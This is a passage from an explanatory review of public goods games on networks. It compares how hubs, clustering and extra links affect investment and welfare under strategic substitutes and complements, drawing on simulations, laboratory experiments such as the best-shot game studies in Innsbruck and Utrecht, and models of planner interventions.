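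*The public goods game on homogeneous and heterogeneous networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2007) describes the same process in simulations with a fixed cost per player. A free-riding hub exploits its neighbours until few of them contribute, and then becomes likely to copy a more successful contributor. Once a hub contributes, its neighbours tend to follow, and the hub rarely changes strategy again.

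In one of their simulations, with 1,000 players on a Barabási–Albert network and r = 1.6, 68% of players ended up contributing. The contributors included almost all the hubs, and the free-riders were players with few neighbours. This is the reverse of the best-shot game under best response, where hubs free-ride and players with few neighbours invest.

None of those contributors was making a best response. The smallest degree in that network was 2, so every pot had at least three members, and a contributor got back at most 1.6/3 = 0.53 of each unit they contributed. If the same players had used best response, all of them would have stopped contributing.

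Huang and colleagues also compared Barabási–Albert networks with a square grid. Free-riders disappeared at a much lower r on the Barabási–Albert networks. Both had a mean degree of 4, so the number of links can't explain this. But the grid also differs in having many short loops and long paths, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of hubs.

Pacheco and colleagues describe the overall effect as turning a local dilemma into a global coordination problem. Each player would still gain by free-riding, but contributors' success across the population depends on how many there already are. In this sense, imitation can give a game without complements the dynamics of a game with them.

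### Clustering and unequal degrees under imitation

In *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) derive an approximate condition for contributions to spread in the game with shared pots. They start with one contributor in a population of free-riders. In each step, a random player copies a neighbour, slightly favouring those with higher payoffs. The condition gives the value of r above which contributing is more likely to take over the population than if payoffs had no influence.

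If everyone has d neighbours and the population is large, their condition reduces to

r > (d + 1)²/(d + 3 + C(d − 1)),

where C is the clustering coefficient. With four neighbours each, the threshold is 3.57 without clustering and 2.94 when C is 0.5. Under best response, players would contribute only if r were above 5.

Clustering enters the formula through the number of pots two neighbours share. They always share each other's pots and the pot of every neighbour they have in common, of which there are C(d − 1) on average. If one has copied the other's decision to contribute, more shared pots mean more of the money comes back to the pair. Clustering therefore helps contributions spread here even though nobody's degree changes.

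Unequal degrees have the opposite effect in this model. On a large random network without clustering, the threshold is 3.63 when three quarters of players have two neighbours and the rest have ten, slightly higher than the 3.57 for equal degrees. Huang and colleagues found that hubs helped, but they added up each player's payoffs from all their games, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged them.

Wang and colleagues can reverse the effect by changing the strength of the links. If each link's strength is inversely proportional to the product of the two players' degrees, links between hubs become weak and those between poorly connected players become strong. On nearly 30,000 random networks of 100 players, this raised the proportion that favoured contributions from 42% to 76%. A network counted as favouring contributions if its threshold was lower than the average group size. These figures describe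 how easily contributions take over from a single player, not how many players invest.

Simulations comparing low and high clustering on scale-free networks give less clear evidence. *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?* (Cimpeanu, Santos and Han, 2023) used a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Players imitated their neighbours on networks of 5,000, and an outside institution could reward cooperators.

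Giving small rewards to many cooperators sometimes reduced cooperation on networks with little clustering, because it helped isolated cooperators survive and free-riders could then exploit them. On highly clustered networks, a small reward was often enough to raise cooperation. Cimpeanu and colleagues add that cooperation often had the most room to increase on these networks, which suggests that clustering alone had not produced high cooperation. They generated the two kinds of network by different methods, so the degree distributions may also have differed.

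### Two different comparisons

A hub's role depends on how players revise their choices. Under best response, the hub compares its own two options. When investments are substitutes, it free-rides because at least one of its many neighbours is likely to provide the good already. Under imitation, the neighbours compare the hub's income with their own. In the game with shared pots, a hub can have a high income simply because it takes part in many games, and its neighbours copy its choice even if that choice lowered its income.

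When players imitate their neighbours, hubs spread investment only if their extra links bring in enough extra income to outweigh the cost of contributing. This does not happen in the best-shot game, because a player can never receive more than one unit of benefit. Even a hub with a hundred investing neighbours earns less as an investor than any free-rider beside it.

The evolutionary simulations on scale-free networks use a game without substitutes and a rule under which players may copy choices that are bad for them. They therefore don't contradict the report by Yu and colleagues that hubs lower investment under substitutes, and they cannot confirm that hubs raise investment under complements.

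## Do people in experiments respond to hubs and clustering as predicted?

In laboratory experiments, people mostly respond to their own number of neighbours as theory predicts. Those with many neighbours tend to free-ride when investments are substitutes and to invest when they are complements. There is less evidence about the share of people who invest across the whole network. When the number of links stays the same, hubs seem to raise investment slightly under substitutes, while clustering has small and inconsistent effects under complements. Adding links has a much larger effect than either.

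### The same networks with both incentives

*Experimental Games on Networks* (Charness, Feri and colleagues, 2014) reports the closest test of the theory. In its first experiment, 240 students at the University of Innsbruck played one of two games in groups of five. In the substitutes game, which was the best-shot game, investing cost 50 points, and each player received 100 if they or at least one neighbour invested. In the complements game, a non-investor received 50 points and an investor received 33.33 for each investing neighbour, so investing earned more than not investing only if at least two neighbours invested.

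The groups played on three networks, named after colours:

- Green is a line, A–B–C–D–E.
- Orange is the same line with an extra link between B and D, which makes B, C and D a triangle.
- Purple is Orange without the link between C and D, so B has three neighbours (A, C and D) and D has two (B and E).

Each participant played 40 rounds, and the computer drew a new network, partners and positions for each round. In some sessions, participants saw the network and their place in it. In others, they knew only how many neighbours they had and the probability that the network was Orange, which was either 20% or 80%. Green and Purple split the remaining probability equally. The second setting matches the model of Galeotti and colleagues, in which players invest if their degree is below some threshold under substitutes, or above some threshold under complements.

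The table shows how often participants invested when they knew only their own number of neighbours.

| Neighbours | Substitutes, Orange 20% likely | Substitutes, Orange 80% likely | Complements, Orange 20% likely | Complements, Orange 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 93% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 28% | 60% | 18% | 31% |
| 3 | 1% | 10% | 44% | 51% |
| All players | 56% | 57% | 14% | 25% |

As the number of neighbours increases, investment falls in both substitutes columns and rises in both complements columns. The networks and probabilities were the same in both games, so only the incentives can explain the reversal.

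Participants with two neighbours were the hardest to predict. Under substitutes, they should in theory free-ride when the Orange network is unlikely and invest when it is likely. In Green and Purple, a player with two neighbours often has a neighbour with only one, who should invest. In Orange, the only player with two neighbours is C, whose neighbours both have three and should free-ride. Investing is worthwhile for a player with two neighbours if the chance of having an investing neighbour is below 50%. In equilibrium, that chance is 67% when Orange is 20% likely and 33% when it is 80% likely. Participants' investment rate rose from 28% to 60% between these two cases, less than the predicted rise from 0% to 100%.

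As a result, the overall share of investors hardly changed. It was 56% when Orange was unlikely and 57% when it was likely. If everyone had followed the equilibrium, it would have been 48% and 66%. So people can respond to their degree roughly as predicted even when the overall share of investors does not change as predicted.

### When people can see the network

When investments are substitutes and players can see the network, there are several equilibria. On the line, for example, B and D can supply everyone, and so can A, C and E. In all three networks, groups moved towards the pattern in which A, C and E invest. The table shows how often each player invested, with their number of neighbours in brackets.

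| Player | Green | Orange | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% (1) | 95% (1) | 93% (1) |
| B | 15% (2) | 9% (3) | 5% (3) |
| C | 67% (2) | 68% (2) | 94% (1) |
| D | 17% (2) | 11% (3) | 18% (2) |
| E | 94% (1) | 91% (1) | 92% (1) |

Degree doesn't fully explain how often players invested. On the line, B, C and D all have two neighbours, yet C invested about four times as often as B or D. B and D could each rely on the player at their end of the line to invest, while C had no neighbour at an end.

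Charness and colleagues suggest that groups preferred this equilibrium because mistakes do less damage in it. If A, C and E invest on the line and one of them stops, only that player goes without the good. If B and D invest and B stops, both A and B go without. This agrees with Boncinelli and Pin's result about error-prone investors.

All five players made the choices that fit this equilibrium in 37% of cases in the first 20 rounds and 68% in the last 20.

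### Choosing how much to invest

Groups reach equilibrium much less often when players choose an amount. Rosenkranz and Weitzel (2011), in *Network Structure and Strategic Investments*, tested the local public goods game of Bramoullé and Kranton with 300 participants in Utrecht. Groups of four played on each of the six connected networks that four players can form, including the star and the line. Each player could invest any amount from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and players earned the most by bringing their neighbourhood's total up to 1. They kept the same partners and position for 20 rounds on each network, and saw everyone's investments after each round. Rosenkranz and Weitzel treated the first five rounds as practice.

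Central players invested less, as predicted. In the star, the centre invested 0.34 on average and the outer players 0.56. On the line, the two middle players invested 0.39 on average and the two at the ends 0.51. But the star's averages are far from its stable equilibrium, in which the centre invests nothing and each outer player invests 1.

Only 2.4% of all decisions belonged to an exact equilibrium. The figure rises to 5.4% if each player is allowed to deviate from equilibrium by up to 0.1. In the star, the outer players supplied the good in every equilibrium that groups reached, and the equilibrium in which only the centre invests never occurred. This fits the earlier calculation that the star's equilibrium with many investors is much easier to reach.

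The number of choices probably explains much of the difference from the Innsbruck results. Four players with 101 options each can produce over 100 million investment patterns, compared with 32 for five players who each choose yes or no. Players also have to agree on how to divide the investment. Even so, 27% of decisions came within 0.1 of the best reply to the neighbours' investments in the previous round, so behaviour wasn't random.

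Central players did not free-ride in a field experiment with farmers in rural India. Caria and Fafchamps (2014), in *Cooperation and Expectations in Networks*, had the farmers play a public goods game once on a star network. Central players' contributions reached more people than outer players' did, but central players contributed the same amount as the average outer player. According to *Expectations, Network Centrality, And Public Good Contributions*, a later account of the study, concern for efficiency or equality should have led central players to contribute more.

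This differs from both the free-riding hub in the best-shot game and the generous hub the design was meant to encourage. Because the farmers played only once, the central farmer couldn't learn whether the others would contribute without help. In Utrecht, a central player could cut back after watching the outer players invest for many rounds.

### Complements need a core

Under complements in the Innsbruck experiment, a well-connected player may still not invest, because each player needs two neighbours who also invest. The largest equilibrium is therefore the 2-core, the largest group in which everyone has at least two neighbours within the group. In the Orange network, this is the triangle of B, C and D. The Green and Purple networks have no 2-core, so nobody invests in equilibrium.

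When participants could see the network, players B, C and D invested 74% of the time in the Orange network. Among all players, the share who invested was 46% in Orange and about 4% in both Green and Purple. B has three neighbours in both Orange and Purple, but invested 75% of the time in Orange and 13% in Purple. B's investment depended on whether its neighbours could also sustain theirs.

The triangle did not always lead to high investment. The computer drew each group of five from one of four separate pools of ten participants. In the last ten rounds, B, C and D invested about 85% of the time in three of the pools and only 11% of the time in the fourth, where participants had almost settled on the equilibrium in which nobody invests.

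Uncertainty about the network made coordination harder. When participants knew only how many neighbours they had, and the Orange network was 80% likely, those with two or three neighbours could again invest in equilibrium. But in the last ten rounds, only 4% of those with two neighbours and 15% of those with three invested.

If everyone with at least two neighbours invests, a player with two neighbours has a 75% chance that both invest and a 25% chance that only one does. Investing earns the player 66.67 points in the first case and 33.33 in the second, an average of 58, compared with a certain 50 for staying out. This advantage soon disappears if a few other players don't invest.

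Charness and colleagues then raised the probability of Orange to 95%, with 40 new participants. Players with two or three neighbours invested often at first, but their investment declined. By the last round, their estimated chance of investing was about 40%, compared with about 70% or more for players in the triangle who knew the network. Investment can therefore decline even in a network with a core large enough to sustain it, because players aren't sure that they belong to the core.

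### Clustering when contributing never pays

Conditional cooperation is a willingness to contribute if others do, even when keeping the money would pay more. It could make clustering important even if contributions are not complements in the payoffs. If a player's cooperative neighbours are also neighbours of one another, they might encourage each other to keep contributing.

Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, tested this idea with groups of 24 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Every player had five neighbours, so the networks had no hubs and all had the same number of links. Clustering ranged from 1.00 in four separate cliques of six to 0.09 in a random regular network, with three networks in between. The small-world simulations by Yu and colleagues covered a far narrower range, from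 0.37 to 0.41.

In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. Each point contributed returned 0.4 points to the contributor and to each of the five neighbours, a total of 2.4, but left the contributor 0.6 points worse off. As in the game with shared pots, that loss was the same whatever the neighbours did, so contributing nothing was always the selfish choice, and contributions were neither substitutes nor complements.

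Contributions declined similarly on all five networks, and Suri and Watts found no statistically significant differences between them in any round. However, they ran only 23 of these games, three to eight on each network. Players in the same game influence one another, so Suri and Watts could have missed a small effect of clustering.

To find out whether players cooperated conditionally, Suri and Watts ran another 30 games in which a computer controlled four of the players. In some games these four always contributed everything, and in others they contributed nothing. On all but one network, each human player had exactly one of the four as a neighbour. The human players contributed more when the four contributed everything and less when they contributed nothing, so they responded to their neighbours.

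But clustering did not make this response stronger. The computer players had about as much effect in the random network as in the cliques, although the random network had less than a tenth as many triangles. Players who belonged to the same triangle did make more similar contributions. Suri and Watts conclude that neighbours can reinforce low contributions as easily as high ones.

The effect also didn't spread beyond direct neighbours. In 20 more games, Suri and Watts placed the four generous computer players in two adjacent pairs. People two steps away from them contributed no more than people in the same positions had in games without computer players. People with two generous neighbours contributed more than those with none, but less than people with one had in the earlier games. Too much generosity may tempt people to free-ride, even in a game where a neighbour's contribution does not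 change the payoff from contributing.

An earlier experiment by Cassar (2007) seemed to find an effect of network structure. According to Suri and Watts, groups of 18 played a prisoner's dilemma on ring, small-world and random networks, and cooperated significantly less on the small-world networks. Suri and Watts object that the gap was about as large in the first 20 of the 80 rounds as it was at the end. Groups that cooperate more at the start tend to keep doing so, so a chance difference at the beginning can look like an effect of the network.

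Hubs may also help conditional cooperators by making contributions visible. Charness and colleagues describe an experiment by Fatas, Meléndez-Jiménez and Solaz (2010) in which all four members of a group benefited from every contribution, and the network determined only whose past contributions each player could see. Contributions were 30–40% higher on the star and the complete network than on the line and the circle. The star and the line have the same number of links, but only the star has a player who can see, and be seen by, everyone else. This effect is separate from hubs' incentives in a networked public goods game, where the links also determine who benefits.

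### Larger groups and networks that people build

On larger networks, people may pay more attention to their own degree than to the overall structure. In an online experiment with strategic complements, Gallo and Yan found that play converged to equilibrium at every position in complex networks of 15 and 21 players, and that participants based their decisions on degree. Both findings can hold if degree is a good guide to the equilibrium choice on those networks. It would be a poor guide on the five-player line under substitutes, where three players have two neighbours but only one of those three invests.

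Clustering can also affect how players learn what others intend to do. In *An Experimental Study on the Effects of Communication, Credibility, and Clustering* (Charness, Feri and colleagues, 2023), groups of eight could communicate before playing a game in which it was difficult to coordinate. Free-form chat was very effective in helping them reach the outcome with the highest total payoff, even though that outcome was not an equilibrium, but restricted messages helped little. Messages spread faster on networks without clustering, probably because fewer went to people who had already received them.

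In other experiments, participants create the hubs themselves. *Connectors and Influencers* (Choi, Goyal and Moisan, 2019) studies a game in which players can buy information or pay for links to people who have bought it. In theory, every equilibrium is a star. In small groups, the hub buys the information and everyone else free-rides. Large groups also have an equilibrium in which the outer players buy information and the hub buys none. The same two patterns occur in the best-shot game on a fixed star.

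The same researchers ran experiments with groups of 8 to 100 people, including a linking game with public goods. In *Large Scale Experiments on Networks*, they report that, in line with theory, participants formed networks with few links, some centralised and unequal and others more equal. Such experiments can show whether hubs emerge and what hubs do, but not how much a hub changes the share of people who invest, because participants choose their links and investments together.

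### Comparing networks with the same number of links

The Innsbruck and Utrecht experiments include four pairs of networks with the same number of links but different hubs or clustering. The Innsbruck pairs under complements come from two later experiments, with 120 and 180 new participants.

| Networks compared | Incentive | What differs | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple and Green, 5 players | Substitutes | Purple has more unequal degrees | 60% and 57% of players |
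| Star and line, 4 players | Substitutes | The star has a hub | 0.50 and 0.45 per player |
| Red and Brown, 5 players | Complements | Red has a triangle | 46% and 52% of players |
| Networks 3 and 2, 20 players | Complements | Network 3 has triangles | 80% and 78% of players |

Under substitutes, investment in both pairs was slightly higher on the network with more unequal degrees. None of these networks has any clustering. In the best-shot game, if players choose once in random order, starting from no investment, an expected 55% of them invest on Purple and 49% on Green, so the direction is as predicted.

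The difference between Purple and Green may not last. It arises because participants at C sometimes free-rode on Green, where they have two neighbours, but almost always invested on Purple, where they have only one. C's choices alone would have produced a gap of about 7 percentage points in the first 20 rounds and 4 in the last 20, as more participants at C on Green learned to invest. If A, C and E are the only investors, the share investing is 60% on both networks.

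Rosenkranz and Weitzel tested the star and the line with different participants, two years apart, which weakens that comparison too. The hub had little effect on how often people invested, since about 83% of decisions on both networks were to invest something. These experiments therefore give only weak evidence that hubs raise investment under substitutes, and no evidence for the fall that Yu and colleagues report. The hubs in these experiments have only three neighbours, far fewer than the hubs in a large scale-free network.

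For complements, comparing Red and Brown is especially informative because they have the same degree distribution, with one player who has three neighbours, three who have two, and one who has one. In Red, C, D and E form a triangle, B is linked to C, and A is linked to B. In Brown, B, C, D and E form a ring, and A is linked to B. The payoffs are the same as before, so investors still need two investing neighbours.

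The 2-core has three players in Red and four in Brown. Participants in the core invested 71% of the time in Red and 64% in Brown, and the rate was higher in Red in all four pools of participants. Charness and colleagues count this as evidence that clustering helps people coordinate, though Red's core may also have been easier to coordinate because only three people had to agree. Brown still had more investors overall, because more of its players could invest in equilibrium.

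In the 20-player networks, participants could see the network and knew their own degree but not their position. Networks 2 and 3 have the same degrees, and in both, the 80% of players with at least two neighbours can invest in equilibrium. Investment was already close to that limit without any triangles, so clustering had little room to raise it. Charness and colleagues excluded one participant from the figure for Network 3 for anomalous behaviour.

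Older coordination experiments suggest that clustering can help when there is more room for improvement. Charness and colleagues describe a comparison by Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser (2002) of two 16-player networks in which each player had four neighbours. Participants coordinated on the better equilibrium more often on a ring, which has many triangles, than on a grid, which has none. However, an extra neighbour who didn't cooperate could change a player's payoff in that game, unlike in games where only the number of investors counts.

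Extra links had a much clearer effect. Network 1 has 20 links and Network 2 has 27, and neither has any clustering. Under complements, the share of investors was 29% on Network 1 and 78% on Network 2. The largest share possible in equilibrium rises only from 60% to 80%, so most of the increase came from better coordination. Investment fell sharply over time in two of the three sessions on Network 1 but stayed high in every session on Network 2. More links can raise the payoff from successful coordination and make it less likely that coordination fails because one neighbour hesitates.

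Under substitutes, extra links reduced investment instead. In the Utrecht experiment, average investment fell from 0.50 on the star and 0.45 on the line, which have three links each, to 0.29 on the complete network, which has six. The share of decisions in which people invested something fell from about 83% to 64%. These results support the earlier suspicion that differences in mean degree could have produced the trends Yu and colleagues reported.

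None of these experiments isolates the effect of clustering under substitutes. The closest comparison is between two Utrecht networks with four players and four links each: a triangle with a fourth player attached, and a ring. Average investment was higher on the triangle network (0.39 versus 0.36), but a smaller share of decisions there were to invest anything (72% versus 78%). The triangle network also has more unequal degrees, so we can't attribute either difference to clustering alone.

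Researchers could run a cleaner test by using the best-shot game on the networks Suri and Watts designed. In equilibrium, each clique of six would have one investor, or 17% of players. On a large random network where everyone has five neighbours, the random-order formula gives about 30% investors.

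## Does a larger share of investors leave people better off?

A larger equilibrium share of investors leaves people better off when investments are complements, but often worse off when they are substitutes. For example, everyone has access to the good in every equilibrium of the best-shot game, so extra investors only add to the total cost of investment. A larger share can still leave people better off under substitutes if a second investor in a neighbourhood brings enough extra benefit to the people there.

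### Everyone has the good in every best-shot equilibrium

In a best-shot equilibrium, each player either invests or has an investing neighbour, so each receives a benefit of 1. Welfare, the sum of all payoffs, is therefore

number of players − c × number of investors.

On the five-player star, welfare is 5 − c if the hub invests and 5 − 4c if the outer players do. The next table applies the formula to the earlier comparison of hubs and clustering, with c = ½.

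| Welfare per player | Everyone has 4 neighbours | Three quarters have 2, one quarter have 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cliques | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Large random network | 0.83 | 0.76 |

Clustering raises welfare in both columns and unequal degrees lower it in both rows, the reverse of their effects on the share of investors.

Kempe, Yu and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Inducing Equilibria in Networked Public Goods Games through Network Structure Modification*, write that equilibria involve significant underinvestment in practically all public goods scenarios. This is not true of the best-shot game, which fits one of their own examples, a tool that one friend can lend to others. The outcome with the highest welfare gives everyone access to the good, because any player without it could invest and raise welfare by at least 1 − c, and it does so with as few investors as possible. Every equilibrium also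 gives everyone access, so it has at least as many investors as the highest-welfare outcome.

### Linking two hubs

Galeotti and colleagues show with their example of two stars that a new link can lower welfare. Each star has five outer players, and welfare is 12 − 2c when only the hubs invest. Once the hubs are linked, every equilibrium has either six or ten investors, so welfare falls to 12 − 6c or 12 − 10c.

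The two hubs could still provide the good to all 12 players after the link forms. But each hub can now rely on the other, and would save c by no longer contributing, even though five players would then lose the good. More generally, Bramoullé and Kranton note that a new link gives people access to more of the good but weakens their incentive to contribute, so welfare can be higher when some links are missing.

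However, the example starts from the best equilibrium, which players seldom reach on their own. If each player chooses once, in random order, starting from no investment, a hub in a separate star has a 1/6 chance of investing, because it must choose before all five of its outer players. Linking the hubs lowers that chance to 11/72, because a hub now won't invest if the other already has. The link rules out the best equilibrium, but it raises the expected number of investors only from 8.67 to 8.78.

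### Who should invest?

In the mean-field model of López-Pintado, the network changes all the time, so some players go without the good and there can be too few investors. If everyone has d neighbours, the share of investors that maximises welfare is

1 − (c/(d + 1))^(1/d),

which is always higher than the equilibrium share.

López-Pintado also considers a population in which half the players have a high degree and half a low one. In equilibrium, the better-connected players invest less often than the others. In the pattern with the highest welfare, they invest more often. (The paper's introduction states this the wrong way round, but its formal result and closing discussion agree.)

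The table applies the same model to the networks above, again with c = ½.

| Degrees | Pattern | Share of investors | Players who have the good | Welfare per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 | Equilibrium | 28% | 80% | 0.66 |
| All 4 | Highest welfare | 44% | 94% | 0.72 |
| Three quarters 2, one quarter 10 | Equilibrium | 44% | 80% | 0.58 |
| Three quarters 2, one quarter 10 | Highest welfare | 25% | 89% | 0.77 |

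In equilibrium, hubs raise the share of people who invest from 28% to 44%, but no more people have the good than before, so welfare falls. Hubs also make a better outcome possible. In the best pattern on the network with hubs, only 25% of people invest and all of them are hubs, but in equilibrium 94% of hubs free-ride.

Free-riding benefits the hubs themselves. Galeotti and colleagues show that when players know only their own degree, better-connected players expect to earn more than poorly connected ones, whether actions are strategic substitutes or complements.

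The result can differ if people choose their own links. Kinateder and Merlino (2022) cite a model by Galeotti and Goyal in which large contributors form a linked core and everyone else links to them. These large contributors are the hubs because people want links to those who contribute.

A hub can save others the cost of investing only if it can share with many of them. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues, 2025) limits each buyer to sharing with at most k neighbours, as when a streaming service limits the number of users on an account. Serving n players then takes at least n/(k + 1) buyers, however many neighbours the hubs have.

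On a star with 100 outer players and k = 4, the hub can serve only four of them, so the other 96 have to buy. They then share with the hub, which stops buying, so all 100 outer players end up buying. The equilibrium where only the hub buys no longer exists. For networks with one-way links, Deligkas and colleagues prove that an equilibrium can have up to k + 1 times as many buyers as necessary.

### Finding the equilibrium with the fewest investors

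Dall'Asta and colleagues ask how a planner could reach the best-shot equilibrium with the fewest investors. This is easy on a star, because paying the hub to invest leads all the outer players to stop. In general the problem is NP-hard, and choosing the best-connected players does not always solve it. In one equilibrium of their 20-player scale-free network, only four players invest. Two of them have just three neighbours each, while a hub with ten neighbours free-rides.

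Their solution does not require the planner to know the network. At each step, the planner pays a random free-rider to invest and waits for the others to adjust. The adjustment affects only players within two links of the free-rider. If the new equilibrium has fewer investors, the planner keeps it. If it has j more, the planner keeps it at step t with probability t^(−εj), and otherwise reverses the payments. Accepting some worse equilibria early on helps the planner avoid getting stuck.

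If ε is small enough, this procedure is certain to find the minimum eventually, but it can take extremely long. To guarantee this, ε must be less than 1 divided by the product of the number of equilibria and the difference between the most and fewest investors. For the 20-player regular network, which has 128 equilibria with four to eight investors, that limit is 1/512. At that value, the planner would still accept an extra investor 97% of the time after a million steps.

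Dall'Asta and colleagues therefore tested faster versions on 50 networks of each kind. On regular networks, at least half of the runs found the minimum even with ε at 1,000 times the limit. On scale-free networks, the procedure was less accurate because it could get stuck in equilibria with many more investors than necessary.

If there is no planner and only investors make mistakes, players end up in the long run in the equilibrium with the most investors, which is also the most expensive. *Stochastic Stability in the Best Shot Game* (Boncinelli and Pin, 2010) illustrates this with five commuters. Ann and Eve don't know each other, but both know Bob, Cindy and Dan, who are strangers to one another. Either Ann and Eve drive and give the others lifts, or Bob, Cindy and Dan drive. It takes two breakdowns to move the group out of the first arrangement and three to move it out of the second. But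 if free-riders also invest by mistake often enough, any equilibrium can last.

The participants in Innsbruck also tended towards an equilibrium with more investors and lower group earnings. On the five-player line, A, C and E usually invested, which earned the group 350 points per round. If only B and D had invested, the group would have earned 400.

Extra investors provide some protection against failed investments. Suppose each investment on the five-player star fails 10% of the time. If the four outer players invest instead of the hub, the hub's chance of having the good rises from 90% to 99.99%, but each outer player's stays at 90%. The three extra investments are worth their cost only if c is below about 0.03.

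### When a second investor adds value

Suppose the first investor in a neighbourhood is still worth 1 to each player there, but each further investor is worth v instead of nothing, where v is less than c. Players still invest only if no neighbour does, so the equilibria are the same, but players now gain from having several investors nearby.

An investor with d neighbours belongs to d + 1 neighbourhoods, counting their own. Adding up the benefits and costs for n players gives

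welfare = n(1 − v) + the sum over all investors of [v(d + 1) − c].

If everyone has d neighbours and investing costs c, a larger share of investors raises welfare when the value of a second investor, v, is above c/(d + 1) and lowers it when v is below. With four neighbours each, the threshold is only a fifth of the cost.

This can reverse the effect of clustering on welfare. With c = ½ and v = 0.2, welfare per player is 0.90 in separate cliques and 0.97 in the large random network. Hubs still lower welfare in the earlier example, to 0.91. They lower it at any v below c, because they raise the share of players who invest from 33% to 48% but raise the average number of investors in a neighbourhood only from 1.67 to 1.74.

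Equilibria can now have too few investors. In a clique of five, a second investor would add 5 × 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.5 to total welfare but would personally lose 0.3. So only one player invests, and total welfare is 4.5, although it would be 6.5 if all five invested.

*Refinement of the Equilibrium of Public Goods Games over Networks* (Pandit and Kulkarni, 2016) studies a game where players choose how much to invest, and compares two extremes of how benefits grow. If benefits level off once players have what they would provide alone, welfare is a constant minus the total cost. If benefits keep rising at a rate close to the cost of investing, each unit invested adds to welfare in proportion to the investor's number of neighbours. The best equilibrium then approaches an all-or-nothing one whose investors have the most neighbours in total.

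When players can choose how much to invest, the share of investors also becomes a poor guide to cost. In a large random network where each player has four neighbours, one equilibrium has everyone investing a fifth of a unit. The share of investors is 100%, but the cost per player is 0.2c, compared with 0.33c when a third of the players invest a full unit each. Pandit and Kulkarni show that, if benefits level off, an equilibrium where everyone invests is at least as good as any in which each player invests a full unit or nothing. However, the equilibrium where everyone invests may be unstable, as it is in this example.

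### Under complements, more investment is better

Under complements, if one equilibrium has all the investors of another and some more, every player does at least as well in the larger one. Each player has at least as many investing neighbours there, so keeping their choice from the smaller equilibrium would give them no lower a payoff than before. In equilibrium, their actual choice must do at least as well as that. The largest equilibrium is therefore the best one for everyone.

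Even that equilibrium can have too few investors. With the convex payoffs from the first section, three people who all know one another would each earn 7 − 6 = 1 if they all invested. But any one of them could earn 3 by not investing, so nobody invests and all three earn nothing.

A hub can make this gap larger. On the five-player star, nobody invests in equilibrium. If everyone invested, the hub would earn 25 and each outer player would lose 3, for a total of 13. The outer players won't invest for the hub's benefit unless someone compensates them. If the hub paid each of them 5 for investing, everyone would be better off than in equilibrium, and nobody would want to stop investing.

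### Changing the network to bring about investment

Kempe and colleagues study a planner who changes the links instead of the payoffs, for example by holding community meetings where neighbours get to know one another. Adding or removing a link uses part of the planner's budget. The problem is to determine whether the budget is enough to create an equilibrium with the desired investors. The table shows when a computer can solve this problem efficiently ("easy") and when it is NP-hard ("hard"). S-shaped benefits are convex at first and concave later.

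| Who should invest | Concave, convex or S-shaped benefits | Any non-decreasing benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | easy | hard |
| Exactly a chosen group | easy | hard |
| At least a chosen group | hard | hard |
| At least a chosen number of players | hard | hard |

Choosing the exact group makes the problem easier because the planner knows how many investing neighbours each player will have. Links between two non-investors don't matter, so the planner can handle each non-investor separately, making the cheapest changes to their links with the group that keep them from investing. Each member of the group needs the number of neighbours they have within it to fall in some range, and Kempe and colleagues turn this into a matching problem that computers can solve quickly. With other benefit functions, the acceptable numbers can have gaps, such as zero or five but nothing in between, and the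 method no longer works.

If the planner wants at least a certain number of investors but doesn't mind who they are, the problem is computationally hard even when no links can change. In the best-shot game, the problem includes finding the largest independent set.

The choice of goal matters as much as the difficulty of reaching it. In the two linked stars, a planner who wants exactly the two hubs to invest can remove the link between them, which makes welfare of 12 − 2c possible again. A planner who wants everyone to invest would have to remove every link, because nobody in a best-shot game invests if a neighbour does. Welfare would then be 12 − 12c, lower than in any equilibrium on the original network. The cases that are easy to solve also leave out the hard problem of deciding which group should invest.

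Under complements, adding links can raise welfare. If four new links join the outer players of the five-player star in a ring, each outer player has three neighbours. All five players can then invest, which raises welfare from 0 to 25 + 4 × 9 = 61. But nobody investing is still an equilibrium, and the method of Kempe and colleagues only ensures that the desired equilibrium exists, not that players reach it.

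*Network Interventions* (Dasaratha and Shah, 2026) compares subsidising links with subsidising investment when players choose both their links and how much to invest. Investments are complements, as in the linear model. If the link itself benefits the two players, or at least does not harm them, the planner should not subsidise it. Subsidising investment is cheaper, because players who invest more also choose to strengthen their links. If the link itself is a drawback for two connected players, a planner who subsidises both players' investments should subsidise their link too.

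The answer reverses if players ignore the investment game when choosing their links. Subsidising investment then does not strengthen the network, and Dasaratha and Shah show that the planner should subsidise links and not investment if players already have a strong enough reason to form links.
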